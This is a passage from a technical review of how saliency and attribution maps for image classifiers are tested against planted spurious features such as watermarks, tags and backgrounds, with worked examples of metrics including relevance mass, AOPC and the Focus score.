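Suppose every dog in the training data stands in a bamboo forest and every bird is in the sky. The background and the animal then both predict the label perfectly, so, as with the stars and moons, a classifier can use either cue or both and get the same test score. Zhou and colleagues warn that the cue that looks easiest to researchers may not be the easiest for a network to learn. Earlier research, for example, found that networks are unusually biased toward texture.

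Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) ran this dog-and-bird experiment in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*. They used outlines to cut the animals out of 5,000 pictures of dogs and 5,000 of birds, then pasted all the birds onto skies and all the dogs onto bamboo forests. Their network had five convolutional and three fully connected layers, and reached 94% accuracy when trained on the original pictures. To confirm that the network trained on the new pictures had learned the backgrounds, they tested it on skies and bamboo forests without animals. It labelled 97% of them as the animal that had been paired with that background, the same accuracy as with the animals present.

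They then tested fifteen attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients and LRP but not Grad-CAM or Score-CAM, by comparing each method's maps with two ideal maps. One ideal map puts all the attribution on the background and none on the animal. The other weights that map by the attribution the method gives to the same background without an animal. They measured the match with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the visual structure of two images and equals 1 if they are identical. A map of random noise scored about 0.000003.

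On the first ideal map, Integrated Gradients scored 0.70 and LRP with the epsilon rule scored 0.65. Eleven other methods scored between 0.44 and 0.69, and two variants of SmoothGrad scored below 0.1. On the second ideal map, all fifteen methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the methods can identify a spurious background, but the second comparison is weak support for this because each method's own output forms part of the map it is compared with. For example, VarGrad, which maps how much the gradient varies when noise is added to the picture, scored 0.08 on the first ideal map and 0.98 on the second.

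The study also had 54 people play quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw pictures of dogs with a network's predictions and attribution maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the network for sale. For a normal network, the median ratings were 4 with gradient maps, 4 with SmoothGrad and 3 with Integrated Gradients. For a network trained to link breeds to backgrounds, the medians were 2 with gradient maps, 2 with SmoothGrad and still 3 with Integrated Gradients. Most participants said that the biased network's maps did not highlight what they expected, but some recommended it anyway.

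Zhou and colleagues object to the first step. They trained a model on the same dataset and found that it did well on backgrounds alone, on animals alone, and on both together. The 97% score on empty backgrounds shows that the network can predict from the background alone, but it may still use the animal when one is present. The first ideal map, which assigns no importance to the animal, may therefore be wrong, in which case a method that correctly marks the animal would be scored lower for doing so.

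The objection is sound, but the experiment still has some value. The network had clearly learned something about the backgrounds, so a map that never marked them would be hard to defend. It is less clear how much the network relied on them in an ordinary test picture. If either the animal or the background is enough to produce the label, removing the background changes little, because the animal still supports the same label. A better check would put the two cues in conflict, for instance by placing birds in bamboo forests and counting how many the network labels "dog".

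Zhou and colleagues' second objection is that a background with a dog-shaped hole reveals that a dog is missing. If a map marks everything around the dog, the network may be using the bamboo, the dog's outline or both.

They make similar objections to *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang and Kim, 2019). Yang and Kim made 100,000 pictures by pasting objects from ten classes, such as dogs and backpacks, into scenes from ten classes, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. Each kind of object appeared equally often in each kind of scene. They trained one classifier to name the object and another to name the scene, and checked what each relied on by removing parts of the pictures.

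| Test pictures | Object classifier | Scene classifier |
|---|---|---|
| object in scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| scene without object | 9.7% | 95.5% |
| object on plain grey | 93.1% | 9.8% |

With ten classes, random guessing gives 10% accuracy. Each object appears equally often with every scene, so neither classifier can use the other's cue as a shortcut. The two must therefore rely on different parts of the same picture, which makes this half of the benchmark reliable.

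The objection applies mainly to the other half, in which Yang and Kim tried to vary how much a classifier relies on a dog pasted into the picture. They trained ten scene classifiers. The first was trained with a dog in every bamboo forest picture and in no others, the second with a dog in every picture of two scene classes, and so on up to all ten. The fewer classes share the dog, the more it reveals about the scene, so Yang and Kim expected a classifier to rely on it more. But the bamboo also predicts the label "bamboo forest" perfectly, and Zhou and colleagues point out that a classifier could always use the scene alone.

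The removal test shows that this worry was partly justified. When the dog appeared only in bamboo forests, the classifier recognised 97% of bamboo forests with the dog and 78% without it, so it relied only partly on the dog even though the dog predicted the class perfectly. The ten classifiers are also closer to two groups than to a graded scale of reliance. Removing the dog lowered accuracy by 14 to 21 percentage points when one to six classes had it, and by almost nothing when seven or more did.

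Grad-CAM followed this pattern well, placing less attribution on the dog where removing it lowered accuracy less. The maps from Integrated Gradients and the other pixel-level methods changed much less, and Guided Backpropagation showed the dog's edges throughout. Zhou and colleagues add that the edited test pictures are unlike those in training, so accuracy could fall for that reason as well as because the cue is missing. This problem is most serious for objects on plain grey. The classifier trained with dogs only in bamboo forests had seen many scenes without a dog, all with labels other than "bamboo forest", so its fall in accuracy is better evidence that it relied on the dog.

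### Label reassignment

Zhou and colleagues avoid the problem of competing cues by making the original cues unreliable. For two classes, their method works as follows:

1. For each picture, keep the original label with probability r, and otherwise switch it to the other class.
2. Add the feature according to the *new* label, for instance by putting a watermark on every picture that is now labelled "cancer".
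3. Train and test the classifier on the new labels.
4. Accept it as a biased model only if its test accuracy is clearly above max(r, 1 − r).

Suppose a collection has 1,000 X-rays with cancer and 1,000 without, and r = 0.8. After step 1, about 800 of the cancer X-rays and 200 of the healthy ones have the label "cancer". A classifier that recognises cancer perfectly but ignores the watermark agrees with these labels only 80% of the time. No classifier can be expected to do better without the watermark, because the labels were switched at random and the X-ray itself doesn't show which ones. The watermark always matches the new labels, so a classifier with 95% accuracy must be using it.

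The limit is max(r, 1 − r) because a low r also leaves information about the label in the picture. With r = 0.2, most labels switch, so a classifier could reach 80% accuracy by predicting the opposite of the original label. For more than two classes, the evaluator sets a probability for each change from an original label to a new one, and the limit is the largest of these probabilities.

At r = 0.5 the new labels are random, so nothing in the original picture helps to predict them. A classifier with nearly perfect accuracy therefore relies almost entirely on the planted feature, and nearly all the attribution should fall there. At higher values of r, it is unclear how much attribution the planted feature should receive. With r = 0.8, one classifier might use only the watermark while another combines it with medical signs, and both could score 95%.

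A classifier can also beat the limit by luck on a small test set. If its expected accuracy is at most p\*, the chance that it gets at least n of N test pictures right is at most the binomial sum

P(n or more correct) = Σₖ C(N, k) (p\*)ᵏ (1 − p\*)ᴺ⁻ᵏ, for k from n to N

With r = 0.5 and 20 test pictures, there are 20 ways to get exactly 19 right and one way to get all 20 right, out of 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 equally likely outcomes. The chance of getting at least 19 right is therefore 21/1,048,576, or about 2 in 100,000. When r = 0.8, that chance rises to about 7%, so 20 pictures are not enough. With 200 pictures and r still at 0.8, the chance of getting at least 190 right (the same 95% accuracy) is about one in a billion.

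Zhou and colleagues trained 100 models with r = 0.5 on pairs of similar bird species, using one of their five planted features for each model. About 70 of the models scored above 95% on the test pictures. The others fell short even though the planted feature was the only useful cue, so an evaluator needs to check each model's test accuracy. The evidence that the successful models relied on the planted feature is much stronger than in the dog-and-bird experiment, yet the maps still often gave that feature too little attribution.

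In a real dataset, a classifier can draw on both spurious and genuine features, and it may use a watermark only for pictures in which the genuine signs are faint. Label reassignment at r = 0.5 excludes such mixtures, which makes it less realistic. It suits a minimum test of whether a map highlights a feature that is the classifier's only source of information.

### The joint effective region

An evaluator who knows that a classifier relies on a watermark can still choose the wrong mask by covering only the watermark. Suppose positive pictures have a watermark at the top edge and negative pictures have one at the bottom. A classifier could use only the top edge and output "negative" whenever there is no watermark there. For a negative picture, a correct map would then mark the empty top edge, but an evaluator whose mask covers only the bottom watermark would count that as an error.

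Zhou and colleagues solve this with the *joint effective region*. The effective region of an edit is the set of pixels it changes, and the joint effective region is the union of these sets over all the edits that any class could receive. In the example, it includes both edges for positive and negative pictures alike. If only one class has a watermark, the region also includes where the watermark would have been in the other class's pictures. If the watermark's position varies, the region includes every possible position.

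The pixels outside this region contain no information about which edit was made. When r = 0.5, they contain no information about the label either, so attribution there is misleading whichever strategy the classifier has learned. The dog-and-bird pictures can't be divided as cleanly, because the background contains the animal's outline. According to Zhou and colleagues, both earlier benchmarks often use only the region edited for the target class, so they may reject correct maps.

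A joint region can be much larger than the visible feature, which makes the test less strict. If the region covers 40% of the picture, about 40% of the attribution in a map of random noise will fall inside it.

### The spurious score

Label reassignment forces a classifier to use the feature. The 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues instead leaves the labels alone and measures how far the finished classifier relies on it. In one of their tasks, the classifier sorts hand X-rays into five age groups, and in training the hospital tag appears on the X-rays of the "pre-puberty" group. The *spurious score* is the proportion of other predictions that change to the linked class when the tag is added:

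spurious score = P( f(x with the feature) = j, given that f(x) ≠ j )

Here f(x) is the predicted class, j is the class linked to the feature, and x is a picture without the feature. Adebayo and colleagues call a model "spurious" if the score is above 0.85 for one of their three features, and "normal" if it is below 0.1 for all three features and every class.

Suppose an evaluator has 200 X-rays without tags, and the model labels 40 of them "pre-puberty". The evaluator leaves out these 40, because adding the tag could not switch them to that class, and pastes the tag onto the other 160. The model now labels 144 of the 160 "pre-puberty", so its score is 144/160 = 0.90 and it can serve as a biased model. A second model that changes its answer for 8 of the 160 scores 0.05, and it can serve as a reference model if its scores for the other features and classes are also low. A third model that changes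 64 answers scores 0.40 and belongs to neither group. Many real classifiers may fall in this middle range, and comparing the two extremes does not show how the maps behave there.

The score handles competing cues well. The model had placed each of the 160 X-rays in another age group based on the bones, so the tag has to outweigh them to change the answer. The dog-and-bird experiment had no such conflict because its test backgrounds contained either no animal or the matching one.

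A low score is less conclusive than a high one. The score counts only changes in the predicted class, so a tag that raises the probability of "pre-puberty" from 5% to 45% may not count. It can also miss reliance that depends on something else in the picture. If a model uses the tag only when the bones already look fairly young, adding the tag to adult hands won't change its predictions. Kim and colleagues therefore test every combination of features and compare pictures that differ in only one. They use simple drawings of letters and boxes so that they can fully control these features. For X-rays, an evaluator can partly check for such reliance by computing the score separately for each age group.

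## Metrics that score a map against the known bias

Once an evaluator has a biased model and a mask for its spurious feature, they can score a map with a metric instead of judging it by eye. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations of AI systems, found more than 400 metrics in 362 sources and merged them into 41 groups. Most tests with planted biases use overlap metrics, which compare the map with the mask, or perturbation metrics, which overwrite the highlighted parts of the image and measure how the classifier's output changes.

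Two metrics can rank the same pair of maps in opposite orders. Consider a picture of 16 pixels, 4 of which hold a watermark, and two maps without negative scores:

| | Four watermark pixels | Twelve other pixels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 5, 5, 1, 1 | 2, 2 and ten zeros | 16 |
| Map B | 2, 2, 2, 2 | twelve ones | 20 |

Map A puts most of its attribution on half of the watermark. Map B spreads attribution evenly over the whole watermark, but gives each pixel outside it half as much as each pixel inside.

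### Relevance mass and relevance rank

Arras and colleagues introduced two metrics that many later tests use. Let M be the mask, K the number of pixels in it, N the number of pixels in the picture and Rₚ the score of pixel p. *Relevance mass accuracy* (RMA) is the share of the total attribution that falls inside the mask:

RMA = Σ Rₚ over the pixels in M / Σ Rₚ over all pixels

*Relevance rank accuracy* (RRA) uses only the order of the pixels:

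RRA = (number of the K highest-scoring pixels that lie in M) / K

Map A has an RMA of 12/16 = 0.75. Its four highest scores are 5, 5, 2 and 2, and only the fives are in the mask, so its RRA is 2/4 = 0.5. Map B has an RMA of 8/20 = 0.4 and an RRA of 4/4 = 1.0. Map A therefore scores higher on RMA but lower on RRA. Schaaf and colleagues found the same pattern in real maps, where Grad-CAM often had the highest RMA of their four methods but consistently did poorly on RRA.

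Both rankings are valid. RMA is higher when less of the attribution falls outside the feature, and RRA is higher when more of the feature's pixels rank above the rest of the image. An evaluator who looks only at the brightest pixels in map B would see the exact outline of the watermark, even though 60% of the attribution lies outside it.

The chance level is 0.25 for both metrics. Randomly shuffling a map's scores among the pixels gives each pixel 1/16 of the total on average, so the four mask pixels hold 4/16. Each of the four highest scores also has a 4-in-16 chance of landing in the mask. In general, the chance level is K/N, the mask's share of the picture.

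Scores for masks of different sizes are therefore hard to compare. An RMA of 0.3 is six times the chance level for a ball that covers 5% of the picture, while 0.7 is barely above chance for a cat whose box covers 60%. Schaaf and colleagues suspected that the large boxes had raised their RRA scores for cats. They also enlarged the masks by half, which raised the chance level by half.

RMA can mislead because a map with one bright pixel inside the mask and zeros everywhere else gets a perfect score. Squaring the scores also raises RMA, from 0.75 to 0.87 for map A and from 0.4 to 0.57 for map B, but leaves RRA unchanged because the order of the pixels stays the same. RRA can be unreliable when pixels have tied scores. If a Grad-CAM map is zero over most of the picture, the K highest scores may include many zeros, and the program's tie-breaking rule then determines which of those pixels count.

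RMA also breaks down if a map contains negative scores. With 3 inside the mask and 2 and −4 outside it, the total is 1 and the "share" inside the mask is 3. Arras and colleagues therefore convert every map to non-negative scores first. The *attribution percentage* that Zhou and colleagues use has the conversion built in:

Attr%(F) = Σ |sᵢ| over the pixels in F / Σ |sᵢ| over all pixels

Here sᵢ is the score of pixel i, and F is usually the joint effective region. If the map is non-negative and both metrics use the same region, this metric equals RMA and so has the same chance level. For signed maps, it gives evidence against the class the same weight as evidence for it.

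Clark and colleagues divide by the size of the feature. Their *relative importance on the watermark* (RIW) is the mean attribution per watermark pixel divided by the mean over the whole picture. For a non-negative map, it follows directly from RMA:

RIW = (Σ Rₚ over M / K) / (Σ Rₚ over all pixels / N) = RMA × N/K = RMA / (K/N)

Map A scores 0.75/0.25 = 3 and map B scores 0.4/0.25 = 1.6. The chance score is 1 for any mask, which makes masks of different sizes easier to compare. But the highest possible score is N/K, which is larger for small features. It is 4 in the 16-pixel picture, 100 for a tag that covers 1% of a picture, and 1.67 for a background that covers 60%.

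An RIW can also make attribution seem more concentrated on the watermark than it is. The watermark in Clark and colleagues' pictures covers 1,983 of 16,384 pixels, or 12%. With an RIW of 2, the watermark's pixels get twice the average attribution, but 76% of the attribution is still outside the watermark.

### Metrics that use only the brightest pixels

Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, planted hospital tags, bright vertical lines and a slanted obstruction in chest X-rays. They score a map by its *confounder sensitivity*, "confounder" being their word for the spurious feature:

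CS = (number of mask pixels among the top 10% of all pixels) / K

By design, the metric doesn't penalise attribution outside the mask, since the classifier may also use genuine signs of disease. A map scores high when the whole feature is near the top of its ranking. A random map scores 0.1 on average, whatever the size of the mask.

The fixed 10% limits the score for large features. The top tenth of the picture contains 0.1 × N pixels, so the score cannot exceed 0.1 × N/K, which is below 1 when the feature covers more than a tenth of the picture. The limit is 0.4 for a feature that covers a quarter of the picture and 0.17 for a background that covers 60%. In the 16-pixel picture, a tenth is 1.6 pixels, which rounds up to two. Maps A and B both have their two highest scores in the mask, so both get 2/4 = 0.5, the highest score that two pixels allow.

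Small features have the opposite problem. If a tag covers 1% of the picture, a map can rank another 9% of the picture above the tag and still score 1.

The *pointing game* looks only at each map's highest-scoring pixel and counts a hit if that pixel lies in the mask. The score is the fraction of pictures that are hits. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016) introduced it to test whether maps can pick out one object in a crowded scene, without requiring them to mark the object's full extent. Both example maps score a hit. The chance level for a randomly chosen pixel is again the mask's share of the picture.

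That chance level is often too low a baseline, because photographers tend to put their subject in the middle. Arras and colleagues note that always pointing to the centre already does well. A spurious tag in a corner avoids this problem, but some versions of the game allow a margin of error. *There and Back Again* (2020), for example, counts a hit within 15 pixels of the object. For a tag of 20 × 10 pixels, away from the edges of a 224 × 224 picture, this margin raises the chance level from 0.4% to 3.6%.

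*Intersection over union* (IoU) first turns the map into a region P by keeping the pixels above some threshold, and then compares this region with the mask:

IoU = (number of pixels in both P and M) / (number of pixels in P or M or both)

IoU is highest when the marked region matches the mask exactly, so a map loses points for marking too much or too little. Arras and colleagues criticize this because a classifier may use only part of an object, in which case a correct map should not cover all of it. The score also depends on the threshold. At a threshold of 60% of each map's highest score, map A keeps its two fives and scores 2/4 = 0.5, while map B keeps exactly the watermark and scores 1. At 30%, map A keeps four pixels and scores 2/6 = 0.33, while map B keeps the whole picture and scores 4/16 = 0.25.

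The chance level of IoU also depends on the size of the region. A random region of four pixels scores about 0.16 here on average. Marking the entire picture scores 0.25, so a map can beat random guessing without any information about where the watermark is.

| Metric | Chance | Maximum | Map A | Map B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMA and attribution percentage | 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| RRA | 0.25 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
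| RIW | 1 | 4 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| Confounder sensitivity (top two pixels) | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Pointing game | 0.25 | hit | hit | hit |
| IoU, threshold 60% | varies with region | 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| IoU, threshold 30% | varies with region | 1 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

### Why the reference model needs a score too

The chance levels assume that a map with no information about the classifier spreads its attribution at random, but real maps don't. A sharp white watermark may attract attribution because it is bright or has strong edges, whether or not the classifier uses it.

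Clark and colleagues found that when their biased model saw pictures with the watermark, RIW was around 2 for every method they tested, compared with around 1 on the same pictures without it. But RIW was also around 2 for the reference model trained on watermarks in half of each class, and somewhat higher for the model trained without watermarks. A score of 2 is therefore almost no evidence of whether a model relies on the watermark, though an evaluator who tested only the biased model would probably conclude that the methods had found the bias.

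The useful quantity is the difference between the two models' scores on the same pictures. Suppose map A, with its RMA of 0.75, came from a biased model. If the reference model's map scores 0.10, attribution to the watermark has increased with the classifier's reliance on it. If it scores 0.70, the method would flag an unbiased classifier almost as strongly as the biased one.

Sun and colleagues trained classifiers with the feature planted in 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the X-rays with the disease. The 0% classifier is the reference. A good method's confounder sensitivity should be low for that classifier and rise with the planted share, but Guided Backpropagation scored about the same at 0% as at higher shares. However, to be sure that the feature mattered, Sun and colleagues kept only the X-rays whose predicted class changed when they added it. If they applied this rule to the 0% classifier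 as well, the feature did affect its predictions on those X-rays, and attributing them to the feature is not clearly a false alarm.

It is also unclear what score a perfect map would get for the biased model. Zhou and colleagues can expect nearly 100% because their labels are random, so the classifier can use only the known bias. Schaaf and colleagues' biased networks relied only partly on the ball, so an accurate map should also mark some of the cat. A higher overlap score is therefore not always better, and a map with an RMA of 0.6 might be more accurate than one with 0.9.

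Scoring maps against the object to be recognised can also give a correct map a low score, as the baseball bat example showed. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) still reports such scores, but alongside perturbation metrics, which don't assume that the classifier uses the object. Conversely, Akter (2026) argues in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* that better overlap with a brain tumour shows that a map locates the tumour better, but doesn't show that the classifier relies on it more.

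### Area over the perturbation curve

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, proposed a test that requires no mask. It rests on the idea that overwriting the regions a classifier relies on should lower its output quickly. The procedure has four steps:

1. Divide the picture into regions of 9 × 9 pixels and sort them by their scores in the map, highest first.
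2. Record the classifier's output for the original picture, f(x₀).
3. Replace the first region with random colour values and record the new output, f(x₁). Leave that region overwritten, do the same to the next one, and continue for L steps.
4. Average the falls in output: AOPC = (1/(L + 1)) × Σₖ [f(x₀) − f(xₖ)], for k from 0 to L.

The *area over the perturbation curve* (AOPC) is the average of this value over many pictures. Samek and colleagues used 100 steps, which overwrote 15.7% of each picture, and repeated the procedure ten times to even out the effect of the random colours. Running two such configurations on 5,040 pictures took about 36 hours on a workstation with twenty processor cores.

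Suppose the classifier outputs 0.9 for the 16-pixel picture and relies equally on the two pixels that score 5 in map A. Each pixel counts as a region, and there are four steps. With map A, the output goes from 0.9 to 0.5, then to 0.1, and stays there. The falls from 0.9 are 0, 0.4, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8, so AOPC is 2.8/5 = 0.56. In map B, all four watermark pixels tie. If the program starts with the two that the classifier does not use, the falls are 0, 0, 0, 0.4 and 0.8, and AOPC is 0.24. If it starts with the other two, map B also gets 0.56.

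AOPC is thus higher when a map ranks the most influential regions first, whether those regions show a horse or a copyright tag. It has no fixed chance level, because the result depends on how much random damage changes the classifier's output. Evaluators estimate the level by overwriting regions in random order, which gave values from 0.04 to 0.17 for the four cat-and-dog networks of Schaaf and colleagues. A map can also score below random order, as the gradient map did on one of Samek and colleagues' three image datasets.

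One known fault is that overwritten pictures, like the edited ones in Yang and Kim's benchmark, are unlike anything in the training data. The classifier's output may fall simply because the squares of coloured noise are unfamiliar. For planted biases, the noise could even add the feature it should remove. One of Zhou and colleagues' planted features is a band of random pixels, and if a classifier has been trained to link such pixels to a class, its output for that class might rise as the test proceeds.

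The choice of replacement can determine whether a method appears to work. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, tested maps for a classifier of breast MRI scans by removing patches in order of importance and measuring the area *under* the curve, so a lower score is better. When they painted the patches black, Grad-CAM scored 0.347 and random order scored 0.355. When they used the same maps and classifier but made the network leave the patches out of its calculation, Grad-CAM scored 0.336 and random order scored 0.512. This cleaner way of removing patches works because the network is a transformer, which processes an image as separate patches and can skip some of them. Ordinary convolutional networks cannot do this.

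*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) proposes a remedy called remove and retrain (ROAR). The evaluator overwrites the highest-scoring pixels in both training and test pictures, trains a new classifier on the altered training pictures and measures how much accuracy falls on the altered test pictures. Because the new classifier has seen overwritten patches in training, they should no longer confuse it. But retraining takes far more computation, and it introduces another leak. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) explains that the new classifier can learn the class from the shape and position of the patches. For example, if a correct map marks the tag in every tagged horse picture, overwriting the tag leaves a plain rectangle in the same corner of those pictures. The rectangle then predicts "horse" as well as the tag did, so accuracy hardly falls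 and the correct map gets a bad score.

Zhou and colleagues add that a retrained classifier can switch to another feature. If the first classifier used only the tag and the new one reaches the same accuracy using the horse, the tag would count as unimportant under ROAR. This makes ROAR a poor fit for bias detection, which aims to find what one particular trained classifier relies on.

AOPC is also known to fail when either of two features is enough for the prediction, as may have been the case with the animal and the background in the dog-and-bird experiment. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 for "horse" whenever an image contains a horse or the tag. If an image contains both, overwriting only one of them doesn't change the output. A map that ranks the tag first and some grass next then gets an AOPC of 0, the same as a map that marks only grass. Zhou and colleagues describe this fault for all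 tests that remove features one after another.

A related problem arises when the classifier relies on something being absent. In Schaaf and colleagues' test, the biased version of one network had an AOPC of 0.00 or 0.01 on dog pictures with all four methods, below the 0.04 for random order. They suggest that the network relied almost entirely on the ball and classified pictures without one as dogs. If so, the dog pictures contained no evidence to overwrite, and no map could have scored well.

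Clark and colleagues raise an objection to AOPC that applies to bias detection in particular. Some features, which statisticians call *suppressors*, carry no information about the label but help a classifier remove interference from other features. For instance, if a translucent watermark appears equally often on cats and dogs, a classifier may use it to work out what the fur underneath looks like. Overwriting the watermark can change the output, so AOPC gives higher scores to maps that mark it, even though it is not a shortcut and removing it from the data would not correct any bias.

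### The Focus score

Arias-Duart and colleagues avoid both planted features and overwritten pixels. They join four ordinary pictures into a two-by-two mosaic, with two pictures from a target class, such as "cat", and two from other classes. They then compute the map for the target class and measure how much of its positive attribution falls on the two target pictures:

Focus = (R(picture 1) + R(picture 2)) / R(whole mosaic)

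Here R is the sum of the positive scores in an area. The formula is the same as RMA with half of the mosaic as the mask, so the chance level is 0.5. A map scores higher when it highlights the chosen class rather than everything eye-catching. Each picture keeps its original size and pixels, and only the borders between pictures are unlike the images the network was trained on.

To check that the score depends on the classifier, they computed Grad-CAM maps for a trained VGG16 network and for one with random weights. The mean Focus was 0.94 for the trained network and 0.49 for the random one. In a further test on three architectures, randomising only the last layer lowered the mean Focus to about 0.5. Scores also tended to be higher when the two target pictures were next to each other, perhaps because attribution spills over the border between them, so the main experiments place the pictures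 at random.

They compared six methods on three networks and four datasets, but did not include Score-CAM. The means for two of the networks were:

| Dataset | Network | Grad-CAM | LRP | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs vs. Cats | VGG16 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| | ResNet-18 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| MAMe (museum artworks) | VGG16 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| | ResNet-18 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.61 |
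| MIT67 (indoor scenes) | VGG16 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| | ResNet-18 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| ImageNet | VGG16 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| | ResNet-18 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.61 |

Grad-CAM did well everywhere, scoring 0.79 even with AlexNet, a network that classified only 36% of ImageNet pictures correctly. LRP matched Grad-CAM on the more accurate networks but was less dependable on the others. SmoothGrad scored between 0.50 and 0.58, and Arias-Duart and colleagues call SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients almost random.

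Focus may underrate Integrated Gradients, whose maps often mix positive and negative scores from pixel to pixel. If the scores for "cat" in a dog picture alternate between 5 and −5, they cancel out, but Focus discards the negative scores and counts every 5 as evidence for "cat". Some of the near-chance results could therefore come from this rule rather than from Integrated Gradients itself.

Low scores can also point to biases in the classifier. Arias-Duart and colleagues looked for pairs of classes with a low mean Focus and inspected their best and worst mosaics. In a mosaic of peacocks and iguanas with a Focus of 0.49, some of the attribution for "peacock" fell on the round scale on an iguana's jowl, which resembles the eye-spots on a peacock's feathers. Another mosaic, where the scale was hardly visible, scored 0.82. In mosaics of classrooms and kindergartens, the score fell from 0.85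 to 0.60 when a classroom picture had no tables. The classifier seems to rely on eye-spots to recognize peacocks and on tables to recognize classrooms. A developer could add training pictures of peacocks with folded tails or classrooms without tables.

This works only if the feature also appears in another class or is sometimes missing from its own. If every horse picture had a copyright tag and no other picture did, a map that marked only the tags would get a perfect Focus. The score would show that the map is specific to horse pictures, but not that the classifier had learned a shortcut.

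### Whether the metrics are reliable

A metric is of little use for choosing a method if its ranking changes from one picture to the next. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019) tested this with a statistic from psychology, *Krippendorff's alpha*, which measures how well several raters agree. Here each picture acts as a rater that ranks the attribution methods by their scores:

α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

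Dₒ is the disagreement between the rankings, and Dₑ is the disagreement that random rankings would show. An alpha of 1 means every picture gives the same ranking, and 0 means the agreement is no better than chance. Researchers often consider values below 0.65 unreliable. The highest value in the study was 0.48, for AOPC with 100 steps and the average colour as the replacement, so even those rankings differed about half as much as random ones would. The method that scores best by AOPC on one set of pictures may easily not score best on another.

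*Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (Fresz, Loercher and Huber, 2024) applied the same check to mosaics, with better results. For a ResNet50 network, the alpha of the Focus score was 0.88 on mosaics of tabby cats and sports cars and 0.71 on mosaics from all of ImageNet. For the smaller VGG11 network, no value reached 0.6. The reliability of Focus therefore depends on the classifier, and an evaluator can't assume that the 0.71 will hold for a new one.

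Fresz and colleagues also extended Focus to methods that give negative scores. They treat Focus as the *precision* of a map, since it measures the share of positive attribution that falls on the right pictures. They added *specificity*, the share of the attribution on the wrong pictures that is negative, and several other measures borrowed from the evaluation of classifiers. Across all of ImageNet, the alphas for the full set of measures ranged from 0.49 to 0.85. But the measures usually ranked the methods differently, so a metric can be consistent from picture to picture and still disagree with another metric. Maps from B-cos networks, which are designed to produce their own explanations, had high precision but a specificity close to 0 because they contain hardly any negative scores.

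They acknowledge that a reliable metric gives stable results but doesn't necessarily measure the right thing. Like RMA, these metrics give a perfect score to a map that marks a single pixel in the right place. The metrics also reward a map for marking a background that only one class has, as Focus would reward a map that marked only the horse tag.

Other researchers have tested metrics by scoring maps known to be worthless. In *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods*, Stassin, Englebert and colleagues (2023) compared nine real methods and three dummy methods, including random maps, on 14 metrics. Some metrics did not rank the dummies as they should. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, describes a deliberately wrong map called Fake-CAM that scores better than leading methods on existing perturbation metrics. It also reports that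 several of these metrics differ in which methods they rank best. An evaluator can apply the same check with little effort by scoring a random map and an edge detector alongside the real methods.

*Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification* (2023) proposes changing how the classifier is trained to raise alpha. This helps with building a benchmark, but not with examining a classifier that is already trained. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) ranks methods under each of many metrics and reports where the rankings agree, so that one outlying metric can't decide the result. *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (2026) draws on eleven surveys and finds that researchers still rarely acknowledge disagreements between metrics, and often introduce a metric without saying which property it is supposed to measure. It proposes a standard form that would require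 them to state both.

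## The four methods compared on a planted ball and a planted background

Schaaf and colleagues compared Grad-CAM, Score-CAM, Integrated Gradients and LRP using the same networks, pictures and metrics. They planted one bias in a small spot and another across the whole background, and concluded that attribution maps can detect both. Their evidence is good for the bias in the small spot but much weaker for the one in the background.

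### Two datasets and eight networks

For the small bias, a ball was pasted into every cat picture in a set of cat and dog photographs from ImageNet and Kaggle, a website that hosts public datasets. The ball was placed at random but never overlapped the cat, so that attribution to the ball could be distinguished from attribution to the animal. Of the 8,545 pictures, 6,333 were for training, 288 for validation and 1,924 for testing.

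The images for the background bias show apples, bananas, corn, peaches and pineapples pasted onto scenes such as apple trees, plates and desks. In the biased version, apples appear only in front of apple trees, and the other fruits appear in front of other scenes. In the reference version, every fruit appears in front of varied scenes. There are 3,224 fruit pictures, split equally among the five kinds.

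They trained two small convolutional networks, EfficientNet-B0 and MobileNetV1, on each version of each dataset, which makes eight models. All eight had already learned from ImageNet. The researchers froze the first 70 layers of EfficientNet and the first 26 of MobileNet to preserve the geometrical features there. They then measured each model's accuracy on both versions of its dataset:

| Test pictures | Biased EfficientNet | Reference EfficientNet | Biased MobileNet | Reference MobileNet |
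|---|---|---|---|---|
| cats with a ball, dogs without | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| cats and dogs without balls | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| apples only in front of apple trees | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| all fruits in front of varied scenes | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.96 |

The size of the drop roughly indicates how strongly each biased network relied on its planted feature. If half the test pictures show cats, and removing the ball affects only cats, EfficientNet's 25-point drop means it misclassified about half of the cats without the ball. Apples make up a fifth of the fruit pictures, so a network that misclassified nearly every apple without a tree behind it would lose about 20 points. The biased fruit networks lost 20 and 21. Some of their errors may instead be other fruits misclassified as apples because of a tree, but those errors would also show reliance on the tree. The background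 was therefore probably a stronger shortcut than the ball.

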